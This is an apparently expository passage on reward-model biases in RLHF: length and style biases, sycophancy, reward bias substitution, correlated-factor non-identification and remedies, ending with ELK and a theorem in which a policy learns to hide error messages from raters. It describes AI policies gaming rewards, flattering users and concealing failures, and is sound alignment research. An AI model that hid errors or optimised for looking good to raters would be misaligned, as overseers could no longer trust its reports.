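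Developers of recent reward models have tried to reduce length bias by curating their data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, some overcorrected, and their models now favour shorter responses. These models too often score short, incorrect mathematical solutions above correct but wordy ones.

### Formatting and authorship

RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2025) tests reward models on pairs of responses, including pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing length or formatting. The top-ranked model chose the better response 89.0% of the time when that response had the more appealing style, and 74.7% of the time when the styles matched. When the worse response had the more appealing style, accuracy fell to 46.6%, which is below chance. This result is not apparent from the model's overall score of 70.1%.

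Reward models can also pick up on who wrote a response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM users. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the human choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. They then used 84 features of each response, and information about the users and the language models, to predict where reward models succeed.

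Twenty-one language models wrote the responses in PRISM, and authorship was among the strongest predictors. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they would have had to identify them by style. They strongly favoured responses from certain language models, partly in line with human preferences. Their accuracy on unseen pairs fell substantially when a response from a favoured language model lost. Accuracy also fell when the same language model wrote both responses, because authorship could not then help predict which one was preferred.

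During RLHF, every response comes from the same policy, so favouring an author cannot help the reward model rank the responses. But if the reward model identifies authors by style, the policy can raise its score by imitating a favoured author's style without improving its answers.

The reward models also relied too much on length and on compliance with the request. On unseen pairs, they did worse when people had chosen the shorter response or a refusal. They often got such choices right only when the pair was in their training data. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results as associations because the study did not alter one feature of a response while holding the others fixed.

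### Agreement with the user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that matching a user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. The preference model they studied sometimes scored flattering answers higher than truthful ones, and language models became less accurate when a user suggested a wrong answer. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

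More recent results are mixed. Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy features contributed little to their predictions overall. But reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. The models evidently underestimated how much people liked those responses.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama policy against Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent public reward model. When users challenged its initially correct answers, the trained policy abandoned 58% of them, down from 65% before training. So optimising a preference-trained reward doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic.

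They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. After accounting for differences between models and prompts, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average. This suggests that a policy trained to write less might also become more sycophantic, although it doesn't show what raters prefer.

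Personalisation is another example. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2 on 291 comparisons involving responses written with access to stored memories about the user. People preferred those responses 45.0% of the time, but the reward model chose them 81.1% of the time when its input included the memories. Its accuracy was 52.9%, lower than the 55.0% it would have achieved by always choosing the other response. Without the memories in its input, it chose the memory-based responses only 19.6% of the time. A plausible explanation is that its training pairs contained few memories and so didn't show when people want a model to use them.

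### Measuring what a reward model rewards

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used regression to estimate how different features of a text affect a reward model's score. A version of GPT-4 labelled 19 features in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. The researchers then compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, only one of which had trained on this dataset. With the other features held equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the model not trained on HH-RLHF, and 2.09 points higher in the model trained on it. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second.

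Correlated features also make these estimates unreliable. SEAL drops any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeds 5. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. With two features, the factor reaches 5 at a correlation of about 0.9. Dropping one feature makes the other's coefficient more stable but introduces omitted-variable bias.

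Even a precise coefficient describes the reward model only on the texts in the regression. A bonus that has no effect on the labelled responses can dominate the score on other responses, as in the earlier example of the reward 2c + 5(p − c)².

### Suppressing one factor can affect others

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues length might subtract a penalty for each word. Lamparth and colleagues show that the policy can then write less but exploit another factor that the reward model overvalues, a problem they call *reward bias substitution*.

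They demonstrated this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. For every 100 tokens, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the Skywork reward, and they trained four policies at each setting:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Response length in tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
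| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. With the largest penalty, the policy became more confident but less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their values before training, so RLHF alone did not cause the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

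The proposed mechanism is plausible. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence, and that they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it too. The results clearly show that the penalty did harm, but they are weaker evidence for this mechanism. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the shift, the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy, and the experiment used only one reward model and one starting policy.

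Another experiment tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Each model then chose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. That choice depends on the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which changed quite differently:

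| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After correction | Win rate against uncorrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the four newer models (all except DeBERTa), the correlation with length was stronger after the correction than before. The quality of the chosen responses fell significantly for only two of the five models, and by less than two percentage points.

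The mismatch probably arises because some prompts call for longer answers, and those answers also score higher. A trend fitted across prompts then overstates how much length matters within each prompt, so subtracting it penalizes length too heavily. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correction instead left all five models favouring longer answers. This could be because harder problems lead to solutions that are longer and less likely to be right.

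An alternative correction, which compares long and short responses to the same prompt, weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. It improved the chosen responses for four of them but made them worse for the Allen Institute model. (Three of its developers also worked on this evaluation.)

A theorem in the paper shows that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such failures, even if the test includes the true reward. Suppose that people care only about correctness, but the reward model gives equal weight to correctness, length and confidence. A developer removes the length term completely. If the factors are normally distributed with a variance of one, the earlier formula for the optimal policy shows that this changes the true reward by

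−(correlation between length and correctness)/β

where the correlation is the one in the starting policy's responses. If it is −½, the correction raises the true reward by 0.5/β, because the policy no longer pursues length at the expense of correctness. If it is ½, the true reward falls by the same amount, even though length has no value of its own. Similarly, if longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. The test responses and all their scores can be identical in these cases.

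The proof relies on test responses that don't come from the starting policy. If they did, and β were known, a developer could reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy would do, although these estimates become unreliable when the optimised policy is far from the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both quality and other unwanted factors on the optimised policy's own responses. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough of this evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

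### Factors that people value and factors that they don't

Removing a factor from the reward is safe only if the factor has no value and is not a proxy for something valuable. An audit of the Skywork reward model by Wang and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found ten attributes that the model rewarded but that a leading language model judged to make responses worse. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Developers don't need preference data to know that neither triple spaces nor a change of wording that preserves meaning deserves a reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes reversing a reward model's choice by replacing influential words with synonyms.

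Length is different because people sometimes want more detail. Bu and colleagues tested two length corrections on prompts where people favoured the longer response, and both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. In other work, rewards rose with length when the extra text added information. To penalize padding without penalizing thoroughness, a developer needs data that separate the two. Setting the weight on length to zero would assume that length itself doesn't matter to people, which the labels haven't established.

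Confidence is useful when the answer is likely to be right and harmful when it isn't, so no single weight on confidence can be correct for every response. A linear reward could not represent this even if people labelled every possible pair.

Some people value being agreed with, but a developer may not want a model to agree with them when they are wrong. Even if the developer could precisely identify from preference data how much weight people give to agreement, the developer would still consider that weight too high.

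### Telling non-identification from bias, noise and limited capacity

Non-identification cannot explain a reward model's errors on its own training pairs, because all rewards in the identified set predict those pairs equally well. In SEAL, for example, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs. Some of these errors probably reflect noisy or ambiguous labels, since GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times. But GPT-4 and the reward model might share a bias, and the reward model, with 435 million parameters, may also have been too small to learn some of the preferences.

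The evidence for rater bias is different and appears in votes on conflict pairs. If 60% of people choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the flattering answer a reward advantage of 0.41. Collecting more votes makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The clearest evidence of bias comes from experiments that change a single factor. Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive responses were and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Sharma and colleagues' result also suggests bias, but the responses that agreed with the user may have had other merits too.

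The reward models could therefore score confident answers higher because the raters did. If people mark down answers that express uncertainty, a reward model that does the same has learned their preferences correctly. The GRPO experiment shows what can happen when a policy exploits this scoring pattern, but it doesn't show that preference data failed to identify the tradeoff between confidence and correctness.

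The RM-Bench result is similarly ambiguous. A reward model could fail when style favours the worse response because its training data contained too few conflict pairs, because raters preferred attractive formatting, or because it couldn't recognise the better content. The 74.7% accuracy when styles matched suggests that failure to recognise better content was only part of the problem. Votes from well-informed people on the same pairs would help separate the first two explanations. If they chose the better content but the original raters chose the better style on similar pairs, the original labels were biased. If the original data included hardly any such pairs, weak identification would be more likely.

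Rater bias cannot easily explain the gap Christian and colleagues found between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, because both learned from the same raters. Park and colleagues' finding also suggests that the training data left some preferences undetermined, since length became a much better predictor of the implicit reward on the policy's own responses. However, DPO's reward is a sum over tokens, which may by itself make it depend on length.

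The reliance on authorship in PRISM probably has several causes. The data include pairs in which a favoured author's response lost, so they contain some evidence against judging by authorship. But if a reward model measures quality inaccurately, authorship remains useful for predicting the labels however many pairs the model is trained on, as polish did when the network measured correctness with error. To measure the contribution of correlated factors directly, researchers would need accurate factor scores and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, not just a dataset-wide correlation such as UltraFeedback's 0.63.

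## Ways to recover the missing information

When the responses in every training pair differ as much in correctness as in polish, the labels determine only the sum of the weights on the two factors. To learn how people trade correctness off against polish, a developer needs comparisons in which the two differences are unequal, or some other evidence of what people want.

### Choosing informative comparisons

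Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 labels, and people's true weights are again 2 for correctness and 0 for polish. Most pairs differ by (1, 1), but the developer swaps some of them for conflict pairs that differ by (1, −1). The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is then twice the share of conflict pairs:

| Conflict pairs out of 10,000 | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ | Standard error of the sum of the weights | Standard error of their difference |
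|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.031 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The true difference is 2. With 100 conflict pairs, a typical 95% interval for it runs from 1.4 to 2.6, which rules out equal weights. The estimate of the sum is almost as precise as before.

To find such pairs automatically, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose factor difference the past comparisons cover worst. This is the pair with the largest value of

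√(Δzᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δz)

The expression has the same form as the uncertainty penalty in their pessimistic policy. With λ = 0.01 and past pairs that all differ by (1, 1), another such pair scores 1.0, a pair that differs by one point in correctness alone scores 7.1, and a conflict pair scores 14.1. If 100 of the 10,000 past pairs are conflict pairs, another conflict pair scores 8.2, and if 1,000 are, it scores 3.1.

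The rule doesn't account for how predictable the vote is. A conflict pair with a gap of three points on both factors scores three times as high as one with a gap of one point. But 99.8% of people would choose the more correct response in the three-point pair, so each of its labels carries only about a fifth as much information about the tradeoff as a label from the one-point pair. Multiplying the squared score by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the more correct response, would correct this, as in the formula for Fisher information.

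A harder problem is that the rule needs a representation that separates the factors. If a reward model's representation records only the sum of correctness and polish, a difference of (1, −1) becomes zero, and the most informative pair gets the lowest possible score. In a representation with thousands of numbers, many directions will be both rare in the data and irrelevant to people. The rule would use labels on those too, unless the developer restricts it to directions in which the policy is likely to move.

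### Editing one factor at a time

The developer may find few conflict pairs, because the language models that write the responses seldom produce them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want developers to control the factors themselves instead of gathering preference data passively. For example, a developer could have a language model make a response more polished without changing its claims, and ask people to compare the two versions. If the vote splits evenly, polish has a weight of zero, and the existing labels imply a weight of 2 for correctness.

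Rewriting a response rarely changes only one factor. Suppose the polished version drops a few caveats, which makes it 0.2 points less correct. Its true reward is then 0.4 lower, and only 40% of people choose it. A developer who believes that the edit changed only polish will estimate a weight of −0.4 for polish and 2.4 for correctness. If the rewrite instead corrects some small mistakes and becomes 0.2 points more correct, 60% choose it, and the developer will estimate 0.4 for polish and 1.6 for correctness. A reward model with this second pair of weights would give the higher reward to a response that is one point less correct if it is more than four points more polished. Collecting more labels would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

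The side effect does no harm if the developer measures it. With a known difference of (−0.2, 1), the vote gives the equation −0.2w₁ + w₂ = −0.4, which combines with w₁ + w₂ = 2 to give the correct weights. Side effects that vary at random from edit to edit are also fairly harmless, because they tend to cancel. Side effects are dangerous when they are systematic and involve a factor that nobody measured. Making one response more polished and the other less would at least remove the side effects of rewriting itself.

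A small share of constructed pairs can have a large effect. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits such as overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the supervised training data. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they created pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The model learned every trait they tried, and in the goblin experiment it mentioned goblins in half its responses to one set of test prompts. Because the researchers also changed the supervised data, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

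### Labelling the policy's own responses

A developer who doesn't know which conflict pairs will matter can find them by pausing training periodically to collect labels on the policy's latest responses. In the earlier example with a rare answer that is polished but wrong, only about one pair in 5,000 from the starting policy includes that answer. After optimisation with β = 1, about 19 pairs in 1,000 compare it with another response, usually one that is both correct and polished. The reward model predicts that 98% of people will choose the wrong answer in those pairs, but only 12% do. These labels also supply the missing equation, so a reward model trained on them can recover both weights. The true reward at this stage is still higher than before training, so the developer has caught the error in time.

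If the developer instead goes straight to β = 0.25, the policy writes the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and only about one in 1,000 pairs of its responses compares that answer with anything else. People would mostly choose between two equally bad responses, so the developer would learn almost nothing from their votes. Comparing the new policy's responses with the starting policy's would expose the problem immediately, so it makes sense to include some older responses in every round. Even so, the developer would find the problem too late if users already rely on the policy.

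Fresh labels don't guarantee a good reward. Tien and colleagues' robot policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds of relabeling. One round is rarely enough, because the corrected reward model may overrate some other response, which the policy then finds. The quality of new labels also depends on how well raters can see what has gone wrong.

### Ratings, reasons and rubrics

A developer can also keep the same responses and ask raters for more than a choice, such as separate scores for correctness and polish. The reward model would then no longer have to learn the two factors from choices alone, and the developer could use the scores to compute Σ and look for conflict pairs.

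But scores for each factor give z, not the weights w. If the difference in correctness equals the difference in polish in every pair, the weights can still be any two numbers that add up to 2, even with perfect scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had scores for each factor of every UltraFeedback response, but still had to choose the weights of ¼ and ¾ themselves.

Raters' written reasons can provide information about the weights. In Hwang and colleagues' example of the red and blue boxes, a short remark that the box has to hold toys would settle whether size or color matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking for reasons, so that developers can tell which objective a rater had in mind.

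Most reasons raters give are less exact than a developer needs. A rater who says they prefer a response "because it is correct" rules out the weights (0, 2), but not (1, 1) or (1.5, 0.5). If they add that they would have chosen it even if it had been less polished than the other, they have in effect judged a hypothetical conflict pair. Raters may also be wrong about what influenced their choices, so developers need to check their reasons against their choices on real conflict pairs.

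A rubric makes the weights explicit by assigning points to each item. Suppose one response scores one point higher than another on correctness but two points lower on polish. It wins by one point if correctness counts three times as much as polish, and loses by one point if they count equally. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the weights, and weighting all items equally is also a choice. A developer could instead fit the points to people's overall preferences, but if the items rise and fall together in the responses people compared, the points are as undetermined as the weights of any other linear reward. The main advantage of a rubric is that people can see the points and argue about them.

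### Declaring a factor irrelevant

Many methods add an assumption instead of new judgements. If a developer assumes that polish doesn't matter, then w₂ = 0, and since w₁ + w₂ = 2, the weights are (2, 0). This happens to be right in the example, but the method would still return (2, 0) if people's true weights were (1, 1).

Published methods differ in how they determine which properties of a response are irrelevant. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets length. It trains one output to track length and another to score quality without correlating with length, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. RRM (Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs in which one of the responses was written for a different prompt. These pairs are meant to stop the model from rewarding properties that don't depend on the prompt, such as formatting. They can't remove a bias towards agreeing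 with the user, because agreement does depend on the prompt. Crome (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter. It then constructs pairs that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs that differ only in other respects, which it treats as ties. It therefore depends on the list being complete.

Making a reward uncorrelated with length can penalize length even when people don't care about it. Suppose people care only about correctness, c, and their true reward is 2c. Suppose also that correctness and length each have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.6. The true reward is then correlated with length, and a linear reward would have to become 2c − 1.2 × length to remove the correlation. A response that is one point more correct and two points longer than another would score 0.4 points lower, although people would prefer it. A developer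 who removes only part of the correlation makes a smaller version of the same mistake.

Ng and colleagues state the assumptions behind this kind of removal more fully than most. Their theorem for an unwanted property that the developer can measure requires that the text determine all the underlying factors, and that the measured property influence every unwanted factor strongly enough to be noticed. Their other method relies on differences between labelers and keeps only the factors that all labelers consider, so it also removes any good quality that even one labeler ignores. For example, if one labeler never considers whether a response cites its sources, the method treats citations as irrelevant for everybody.

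A better architecture can't replace the missing evidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial reward model was 3.0 points more accurate than the base model on mismatched pairs when training included 10% of them, but less accurate when it included none. Improvements on one factor also need checking against others, since Lamparth and colleagues showed that a length penalty can make a policy more confident and less accurate.

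### Finding unwanted factors in the data

A developer has to know about a factor before declaring it irrelevant. Bhalla and colleagues look for candidates among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal state. They group related features and test which groups are more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. On Dolci, a public preference dataset, the method predicted how a model's responses would change after DPO more accurately across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) than for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). It also revealed that some of the preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on a safety test after DPO.

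Once a person has picked out an unwanted concept, the developer can act on it in four ways:

- Filtering removes the examples, or just the words, in which the concept explains the preference.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal state towards the concept during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
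- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompts and leaves that request out afterwards.

In the experiments with deliberately added traits, these interventions substantially reduced the traits, although word-level filtering worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality. The researchers also tried to undo the heavy use of bold text, emoji, tables and similar formatting that DPO on Dolci had produced. Word-level filtering and reward shaping most reliably returned formatting to its level before DPO, and they generally preserved accuracy. How well they worked depended a lot on the classifier that detected the concept.

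Strong correlation between factors would also cause problems for this method. Its mathematical argument assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, so that each contributes its own term to the reward. One of its two ways of grouping features also combines those whose differences between preferred and rejected responses follow a similar pattern across the dataset. If the two responses always differed in correctness by the same amount as in polish, the features for both would tend to end up in one group. A developer who suppressed that group because it looked like polish would suppress correctness too.

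### Factors and combinations out of reach

People cannot deliberately edit, rate, or write a rubric item for a factor they have not thought of. Labels on the policy's own responses may still expose such a factor, since raters can dislike a response without being able to say why. But this works only if the policy has already begun to exploit the factor and the raters notice that something is wrong.

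Other gaps exist because no one can yet write the responses that would fill them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that complete answers are rarely succinct. If no available model or person can answer some question both completely and succinctly, people can't say how much they would value such an answer. The first examples may come from a later, more capable policy that is already being trained on a reward model's untested estimate of their value. Bhalla and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem because their starting model never showed some of the traits they wanted to study. They had to add those traits through supervised training before preference training could strengthen them.

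A conflict pair is useful only if raters can tell which response is correct. If they can't, they may choose the more polished one.

### When raters overlook a difference

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses this last problem. In its model, the vote on a pair follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = default + attention × reward gap

The default is a bias towards one response for reasons unrelated to its true reward, such as a familiar format. Attention measures how strongly the reward gap affects the choice. The paper distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. In both cases the votes split almost evenly, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a small reward gap.

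This can spoil the benefit of breaking a correlation. Suppose that people judge pairs differing by (1, 1) with full attention, because the better response is obvious. In the conflict pairs, the more correct response looks worse at first sight, and attention is only 0.1. There is no default. The true reward gap in a conflict pair is 2, but only 55% of people choose the more correct response, so the gap appears to be 0.2. The developer solves w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.2 and gets weights of 1.1 and 0.9. The rank condition holds and the standard errors are small, but the estimated weights are nearly equal, even though people on reflection would give polish no weight.

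Low attention also makes labels less informative. By the paper's lower bound, identifying the better response from such labels with at most a 5% chance of error requires at least 82 of them, compared with at least two under full attention.

In another example, people compare every pair of responses and the majority prefers the better response each time, but the learned ranking is still wrong. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw that separates B from C is easy to see. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

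No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce these three votes exactly, because their log odds don't sum to zero around the triangle. The paper tests for the same inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. It accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small and could have a cause other than attention, since the votes combine different people and prompts.

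Choosing better pairs can't help if raters overlook the important difference in those pairs too. Those raters need more time, relevant expertise or tools for checking claims. The paper also proposes recording how long people take to decide. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time contained some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice contained almost none. It is unclear whether this carries over to text, because a rater who misses a factual error may well decide quickly, as though the choice were easy.

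### Choosing the best of three

Another kind of correlation is between people's tastes for different answers. Some users may like technical answers and others plain ones, so a user who likes one technical answer will probably like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this correlation between the *utilities* of alternatives, meaning how much a randomly chosen person values each one. It assumes that these utilities follow a joint normal distribution.

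Pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations. If two technical answers and one plain answer have the same average utility and variance, votes on every pair split evenly, whatever the correlations are. More generally, the paper proves that for three or more alternatives, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict the same pairwise votes.

Asking people to choose the best of all three answers reveals the difference. If the three utilities are independent, each answer wins a third of the time. If the two technical answers have a correlation of 0.9 and the plain answer is independent of both, the plain answer wins 45% of the time, because people who like one technical answer tend to like the other but can choose only one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with enough choices from every set of three alternatives, one can recover all the averages and correlations,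 apart from a common shift and the overall scale. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of alternatives.

They then tested whether this helps predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal average utilities, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while a standard model that ignores correlations was right 50% of the time. On real ratings of films and jokes, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than about a percentage point. The largest gain over the standard model on real data was about two points, on sushi preferences.

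These correlations matter to a developer who wants to personalise responses or offer a varied selection. They are separate from the tradeoff between correctness and polish, which three-way choices cannot reveal if each response is as polished as it is correct. Each response then gets the same reward under the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the predicted shares of first choices are also the same. Longer rankings have the same limitation under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that, under this model, fitting whole rankings gives more precise weights with enough data than splitting them into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But neither method can determine a weight if the responses never differ in the direction it depends on.

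## The argument that this is an alignment risk, and the objections

An AI system is *misaligned*, in the terms of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when it has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The argument that correlated factors in preference data can produce such a system has five premises:

1. In the responses that people can label, something they want usually rises and falls together with something they don't want.
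2. Several rewards therefore fit the labels about equally well.
3. Training selects one of these rewards for reasons unrelated to what people intended.
4. Optimisation, or use on new tasks, takes the policy to cases where the rewards disagree.
5. Standard tests give no warning, because they come from the same pool as the training data.

If all five are true, a system can pass its tests and then competently pursue something that nobody asked for.

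### How well the premises hold up

When two factors are exactly correlated in the preference data, simple algebra shows that several rewards fit the data equally well. When the correlation is strong but not exact, whether the data can separate those rewards depends on how much of it the developer has. The premise that held-out tests can miss a wrong reward is also well supported, since Tien and colleagues' reward models were right on 93% to 98% of held-out pairs but still led to poor policies. However, a developer who already suspects a particular factor can build a test from pairs where that factor and the intended one favor different responses, as RM-Bench does for style.

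There is less evidence that wanted and unwanted factors are strongly correlated in practice. Few published studies measure how factors differ within the pairs that people label, and the figures for length are compatible with a modest correlation between length and quality.

The premise about what training selects is the weakest. When the training data fit several goals, training does favor some over others on grounds that nobody chose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training rewards were consistent with seeking either the color or the shape. But a reward selected for irrelevant reasons can still be close to the intended one. Langosco and colleagues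 note that a misleading proxy is necessary for this kind of failure but not sufficient. They think the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm, and they expect the agent to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or earns reward more often.

The argument therefore shows that failure is possible and hard to detect. Only evidence about particular factors can show how likely it is.

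### Being good and looking good

For most pairs of factors, a developer can learn the tradeoff by having people label pairs of responses in which the two factors conflict. This doesn't work when the factors are being good and looking good to the rater. The two coincide when people can fully check a response. They diverge when a system does work that people can't check, such as writing a very long program, and raters then prefer the response that looks better.

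Suppose the better response looks worse on a quick reading in 200 of 10,000 comparisons, and raters look closely enough to choose it in only 60 of those. In the other 9,800, the better response also looks better, and raters always choose it. A reward for being good then predicts 9,860 labels correctly, and a reward for looking good predicts 9,940. The exceptions favor the wrong reward, whereas the 100 exceptions in the example of the red and blue boxes were enough to favor the right one. Collecting more labels of the same kind increases the wrong reward's lead.

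*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. One network predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video people like best. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with a camera. To predict the video correctly, the network has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, and train it to use that state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it only on scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

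Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the network's representation of events into human terms and answers truthfully. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. Both give the same answer in every scene that people understand, so they have the same loss. If the diamond is gone but a perfectly faked video shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If labelers make even a few mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

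Developers train the reporter on answers instead of comparisons, but the same problem arises as with correctness and polish. The labels fit both candidates, so something other than the labels has to determine which one training produces.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the network has already computed what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

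They apply the same standard to three ways of getting better labels:

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the scene. A simple human simulator would get these scenes wrong. But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss tricks that no person would think of.
- AI assistants could teach people enough to label harder scenes. But training a network to use some fact about the world may take much less computation than finding and explaining that fact to people.
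- People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

Better labels extend the range of scenes in which the reporter has to be truthful, but in the worst case some scenes always lie outside that range. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a solution also needs some regulariser or inductive bias that favors the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers change with the network's internal state or are hard to predict. A bad reporter could also earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would vary a great deal without being more truthful.

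### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) turns this concern into theorems about RLHF. It assumes that a rater sees only part of what an agent did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The rater estimates the reward for each log by averaging over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely it seems, and then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry model. If each course of events always produces the same log, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this estimated reward. The policy that maximizes the learned reward is therefore the one whose work looks best to the rater.

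In one of their examples, an agent has to install software and can hide any error messages. The numbers here are illustrative. The installation works half the time, and success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the error is visible and −7 if it is hidden, and not trying is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, raters think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried, so they value that log at −3.5.

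| What the agent does | Average value according to raters | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Does not try | −3.5 | 0 |

The trained policy hides errors, although this is the worst of the three options. It would leave errors visible if raters thought a silent log had more than a 71% chance of hiding a failure, because they would then value such a log below −5. In the paper's simulation of a similar example, the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

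A general theorem describes what goes wrong in such cases (Theorem 4.5). For any policy,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

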